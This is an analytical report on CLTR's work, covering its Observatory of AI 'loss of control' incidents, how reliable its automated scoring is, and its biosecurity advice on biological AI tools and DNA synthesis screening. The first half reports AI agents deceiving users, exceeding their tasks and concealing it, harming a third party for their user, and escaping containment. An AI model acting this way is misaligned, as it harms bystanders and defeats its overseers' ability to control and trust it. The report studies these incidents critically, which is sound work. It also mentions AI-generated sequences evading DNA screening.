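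The next figures to attract attention came out on 28 August 2026. The Observatory had recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded an average of 11.3 a day, its highest rate so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes this as a sharp rise.

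The comparison with June makes the trend look steeper than it was, because June was unusually quiet. The new record was only about 8 per cent higher than the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day, in March. July's total was slightly below the 319 incidents in the final month of the original study. Incidents rose quickly over the winter, but between March and August they fell and then recovered. The more worrying August finding is that a growing proportion of incidents were severe, with more deception or a clearer conflict with what users wanted.

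"Loss of control" is also a strong name for what the Observatory counts. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its own user could have the place. The agent could not undo this, but its user could still switch it off. Few if any of the Observatory's incidents were losses of control in the sense CLTR uses elsewhere, so they are better understood as possible warning signs.

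### How reliable is the evidence?

People tend to post what is dramatic. Most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye, so the Observatory collects many involving coding agents and very few from hospitals, schools or government offices. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that many users never report what they see, and that some cannot because their work is confidential, so the true number of cases is almost certainly higher.

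The researchers are probably right that most incidents never appear on X, but this doesn't show that the incidents they counted are genuine. Some posts may contain doctored screenshots or leave out what the user had asked for. The scoring prompt penalises promotional posts, jokes and posts that lack context, though the researchers admit that some false reports will get through. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, which lets British patients report side effects of medicines and is useful even though nobody can verify every report. The comparison is only partly fair, because regulators can at least estimate how many people take a medicine, while the Observatory has no equivalent figure for AI.

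The automated scoring is harder to assess. To test it, two human experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their average score was 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that Claude was more reliable than a human, because an average of two people's scores is usually less erratic than one person's, and so easier to match.

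A test on 52 posts also cannot detect rare errors, which matter when only about one screened post in 200 scores 5 or more. If Claude mistakenly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, that would add about 370 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A steady error rate would not explain the winter rise, however, because false reports would have grown only as fast as the number of posts. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the total. Checking a few hundred of the high-scoring posts by hand would help show how accurate the total is.

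The hardest task is telling scheming from error. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a goal its user does not share, or it may have misread the instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt, but they accept that the boundary is "inherently blurred" and that the most harmful incidents are among the least convincing examples of scheming. In one, an internal coding agent at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding an environment. Poor judgement could explain that as well as a hidden goal could.

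The evidence for some incidents depends on what the AI system wrote about its motives. The paper warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Confessions deserve at least as much caution, because chatbots often agree with angry users who accuse them of lying. An agent's actions are much better evidence than its later explanation of them.

Lists with stricter criteria are shorter. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to conceal this. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them, so METR thinks routine checks could have caught them all. Lists that depend on the news also grow more slowly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of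 all kinds between May and July 2026, while the Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. The two count different things, but the gap supports CLTR's claim that conventional databases miss most of this behaviour.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend that governments check public posts against experiments, companies' internal data and reports to regulators, rather than rely on the posts alone. This would require a reporting regime, and CLTR now asks for a tougher one than it did in 2024. According to Eastern Eye, its researchers called in August 2026 for companies to be required to monitor and report serious incidents, and for emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. Verma (2026) shares this concern about detection, and argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's escapes,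 but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do.

### AISI's funding

AISI's Challenge Fund paid for the development of the prototype Observatory and the drafting of the paper. The Observatory is independent of AI companies because it uses public posts, which anyone can study without asking the companies.

The Observatory is less independent of the government. CLTR advises ministers on what AISI should do, and now receives money from AISI. The paper ends by recommending that AI safety institutes, among others, invest in more such monitoring, which could mean more funding for CLTR. Both CLTR and AISI were worried about loss of control before the Observatory existed, so others would have been more likely to challenge a high count of incidents.

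The money does not appear to have softened CLTR's advice. Its researchers later called for compulsory reporting and emergency powers, neither of which the government had provided. They also published their scoring prompt in full, so a more sceptical group could run the same test on its own sample of posts.

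## What has its biosecurity team advised on AI and biological risk?

CLTR's biosecurity team has advised the government to treat chatbots and specialised biological AI tools as different problems, because a rule that suits one may not cover the other. For the specialised tools, it recommended regular monitoring and voluntary guidelines before any law. The team has also worked since 2023 on checks on people who order custom-made DNA. In 2026, ministers considered whether to make those checks compulsory.

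### Chatbots and biological tools

An AI-enabled biological tool is an AI model built for biological data or design tasks, unlike a general chatbot. The UK Health Security Agency uses such tools to predict which strains of avian flu might jump from birds to people.

Chatbots worry biosecurity experts mainly because they could bring existing knowledge to many more people. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, describes in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* how chatbots combine more sources than a person could manage and help users solve specific problems. AI-enabled biological tools may be more useful to people who are already experts. Some could extend what science can do and make deadlier attacks possible, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

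Governments often decide which chatbots to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them, since larger models tend to be more capable. GovAI points out that nobody knows how well this works for biological tools, many of which need only modest computing power. A law aimed at the largest models could miss a small biological tool.

Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose did CLTR's early work on AI and biological risk. In *Report launch*, they describe how they traced the development of a biological weapon from malicious intent to deliberate release and asked where AI might help. They also sorted biological tools by what they can do, how mature they are and which uses are most open to misuse. They wanted a more specific argument than "AI makes bioweapons easier", partly because it would show governments where to intervene. They warned that people could overstate the threat as well as overlook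 it.

Richard Moulange, CLTR's AI–biosecurity policy manager, has since argued that the distinction between the two kinds of AI is starting to blur. He told Transformer that people would soon be sending their biology questions to AI agents. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, raises the related possibility that agents could reduce the expertise people need to use biological tools. If that happens, the two dangers will combine, and more people will have access to the more powerful capabilities. This is the best reason for CLTR to have AI and biology specialists in the same organisation.

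Moulange also worries about governments. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI could help even a state such as Russia build something worse than anything yet seen. A state laboratory would gain little from a chatbot that explains textbook biology, but it might gain a lot from a tool that extends the science.

### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, produced a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design, and searched for tools in each. They found 1,131 and narrowed these to 57 at the frontier of the field. They then assessed each tool's potential contribution to misuse, its maturity and its availability, and gave it a composite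 score.

| Band | Meaning | Finalists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Lowest band | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

These percentages apply only to the 57 finalists. Since the researchers were looking for the most advanced ones, the Red share among all 1,131 tools is probably much lower.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. Anyone can download and modify these tools, and their developers can't recall copies already in circulation. The summary also says that only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

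The index rates what a tool might contribute to misuse, but it doesn't estimate the chance that somebody will misuse the tool successfully. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and the intention to cause harm. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, so a Red rating is better understood as a reason to test a tool closely than as proof that it is dangerous.

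It will also become outdated quickly. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes existing assessments as mostly "static and descriptive". RAND is therefore developing a successor that will search for new tools automatically and keep its ratings up to date. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools.

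### Advice on biological tools

CLTR set out its recommendations before AISI changed its name in 2025. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, asked for three things:

1. A regular assessment of the risks, based on scientific literature and conversations with experts.
2. Public funding, through AISI and the research funder UK Research and Innovation, for safeguards built into the tools.
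3. Guidelines from DSIT on responsible development, which developers would at first promise voluntarily to follow.

The first of these is surprising because CLTR's AI team had asked for rigorous testing of general models before release. Smith and colleagues thought such evaluations were not yet a practical way to assess biological tools. One likely difficulty is that the tools do such different jobs. An examiner can put the same questions to ten chatbots, but a tool that predicts protein shapes and one that plans experiments need separate tests. A literature review covers the whole field with less work, but its quality is limited by what developers publish. The index took a similar approach, and its Red list gives AISI a manageable number of tools to test by hand.

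The second recommendation includes managed access, in which a developer reserves some capabilities for certain users. For example, a vaccine researcher at a known institute might get the full tool, while an anonymous user gets a restricted version. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has since developed this idea in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The framework covers how to set risk levels, divide access into tiers, and verify that a user is legitimate.

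Smith and colleagues did not ask for a law, because they thought nobody yet understood the risks and remedies well enough to decide what it should cover. That was reasonable, because a badly drafted law on biological tools could burden a great many university laboratories, whereas one on frontier models would burden only a few rich companies. But voluntary promises also have a weakness, because if only 3 per cent of tools have safeguards, most developers are not adding them unprompted, and an academic group with a small grant has little money for them.

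### Gene synthesis screening

In gene synthesis screening, makers of custom DNA check what is ordered and who is ordering it. Scientists routinely buy custom DNA for vaccines, diagnostics and basic research. Screening appeals to people worried about AI because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. It can catch a dangerous order whether the design came from a chatbot, a biological tool or a textbook, but biological tools can make dangerous orders harder to detect. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers got AI-generated sequences past the screening software DNA makers were using, which prompted work on better detection.

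The UK's policy starts with the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023, which aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. In it, the government promised to prevent the misuse of engineering biology, the use of engineering methods to design biological products. CLTR's founders had made biosecurity proposals two years earlier in *Future proof*, but the pandemic is more likely to have prompted the strategy, as with the national risk assessment.

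CLTR's link to the next step, government guidance on screening DNA orders, is much clearer. In October 2023 its biosecurity team ran a workshop for DSIT on the obstacles to screening, which Nelson and Rose describe in another *Report launch*. A year later DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Under the guidance, suppliers should verify who a customer is and what the DNA is for, check the order against sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and tell the police about suspicious requests that they cannot resolve. Companies that sell benchtop machines for making DNA should build similar checks into them.

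The guidance is voluntary, so it places no legal duty on suppliers to screen their orders, although making a biological weapon in Britain can carry a life sentence.

DSIT published the guidance on the recommendation of its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). CLTR was a member of that panel by February 2026, but a second group of experts had joined since July 2025, so CLTR may have joined too late to vote on the recommendation.

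In December 2025 CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in the UK, and DSIT invited it to present the findings to officials and the panel the following month. A peer then asked the government what it made of the analysis. Lord Vallance, the science minister, neither accepted nor disputed the findings. He said that DSIT "regularly engages" CLTR and was monitoring how many organisations followed the guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

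*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis, probably CLTR's, that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. The figure is a rough guide, because it depends on how likely a catastrophic attack is and how often screening would stop one, and there is very little data on either.

The government moved closer to legislation in the summer of 2026. In July, its progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), promised to determine within a year whether screening should become a legal requirement. It also promised to explore options for legislation on the risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities, which went further than Smith and colleagues had asked. In August, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, said that ministers might amend existing laws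 to require checks on customers and reports of worrying orders.

The largest announcement came in October. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new non-profit with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in computing and model credits. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work could save many lives, but it does not restrict who can buy DNA or use a risky tool. The announcement does not mention screening or CLTR.

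CLTR is also connected to screening through Piers Millett, one of its directors, who heads IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science), which works on screening. He brings expertise that few think tanks have. But IBBIS's work would become more important if governments required screening, so CLTR's estimates of the benefits deserve an outside check.

### Objections and newer evidence

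Some researchers doubt that AI has added much to the danger so far. An early RAND study found that the chatbots of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the research on chatbots and biological tools, and concludes that the existing ones posed no immediate risk. Another reason for doubt is that an attacker with a good design must still do the hard physical work of producing a weapon.

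These findings describe models that are now very old. According to The Star, The New York Times reported in April 2026 that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons, and later that scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses. The first report shows that safeguards failed, but not that a novice could have carried out the instructions. The second shows what skilled people can do in a laboratory. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes an August 2026 RAND report's lead author as saying that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

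CLTR's advice holds up fairly well against this objection because it asked for monitoring first. Regular assessments take few resources and are a way to learn more about an uncertain risk. Screening is worthwhile even if AI adds no risk, since people could misuse synthetic DNA before chatbots existed. The objection is more serious for strict controls on the tools themselves, which would impose burdens now to prevent a harm that may be some way off.

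Those costs would fall on science. The government's July report credits a Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, and researchers depend on open tools to check and improve one another's work. Smith and colleagues accept that any action should not "unduly hinder innovation". Their compromise is managed access, which would leave most tools open and restrict only the riskiest capabilities. But a verification system could favour well-known universities over competent scientists at small institutes in poor countries. It would also do little about the eight Red tools that are already open source.

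Developers and buyers could also avoid British rules by going abroad. The 1,131 tools in the index came from 76 countries and the finalists from 24, so a British law on biological tools would not apply to most of them. Voluntary guidelines give developers little reason to leave, but they can't be enforced on foreign tools either.

Screening is easier to enforce across borders, because a government can regulate the buyer as well as the seller. Britain could require anyone with public research money to buy only from suppliers that screen, wherever those suppliers are. The United States has started with a similar policy, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it leaves out privately funded work. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on market access could spread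 screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. A terrorist with private money could still look for a supplier that does not screen, but each country that adopts such rules reduces the number of those suppliers.
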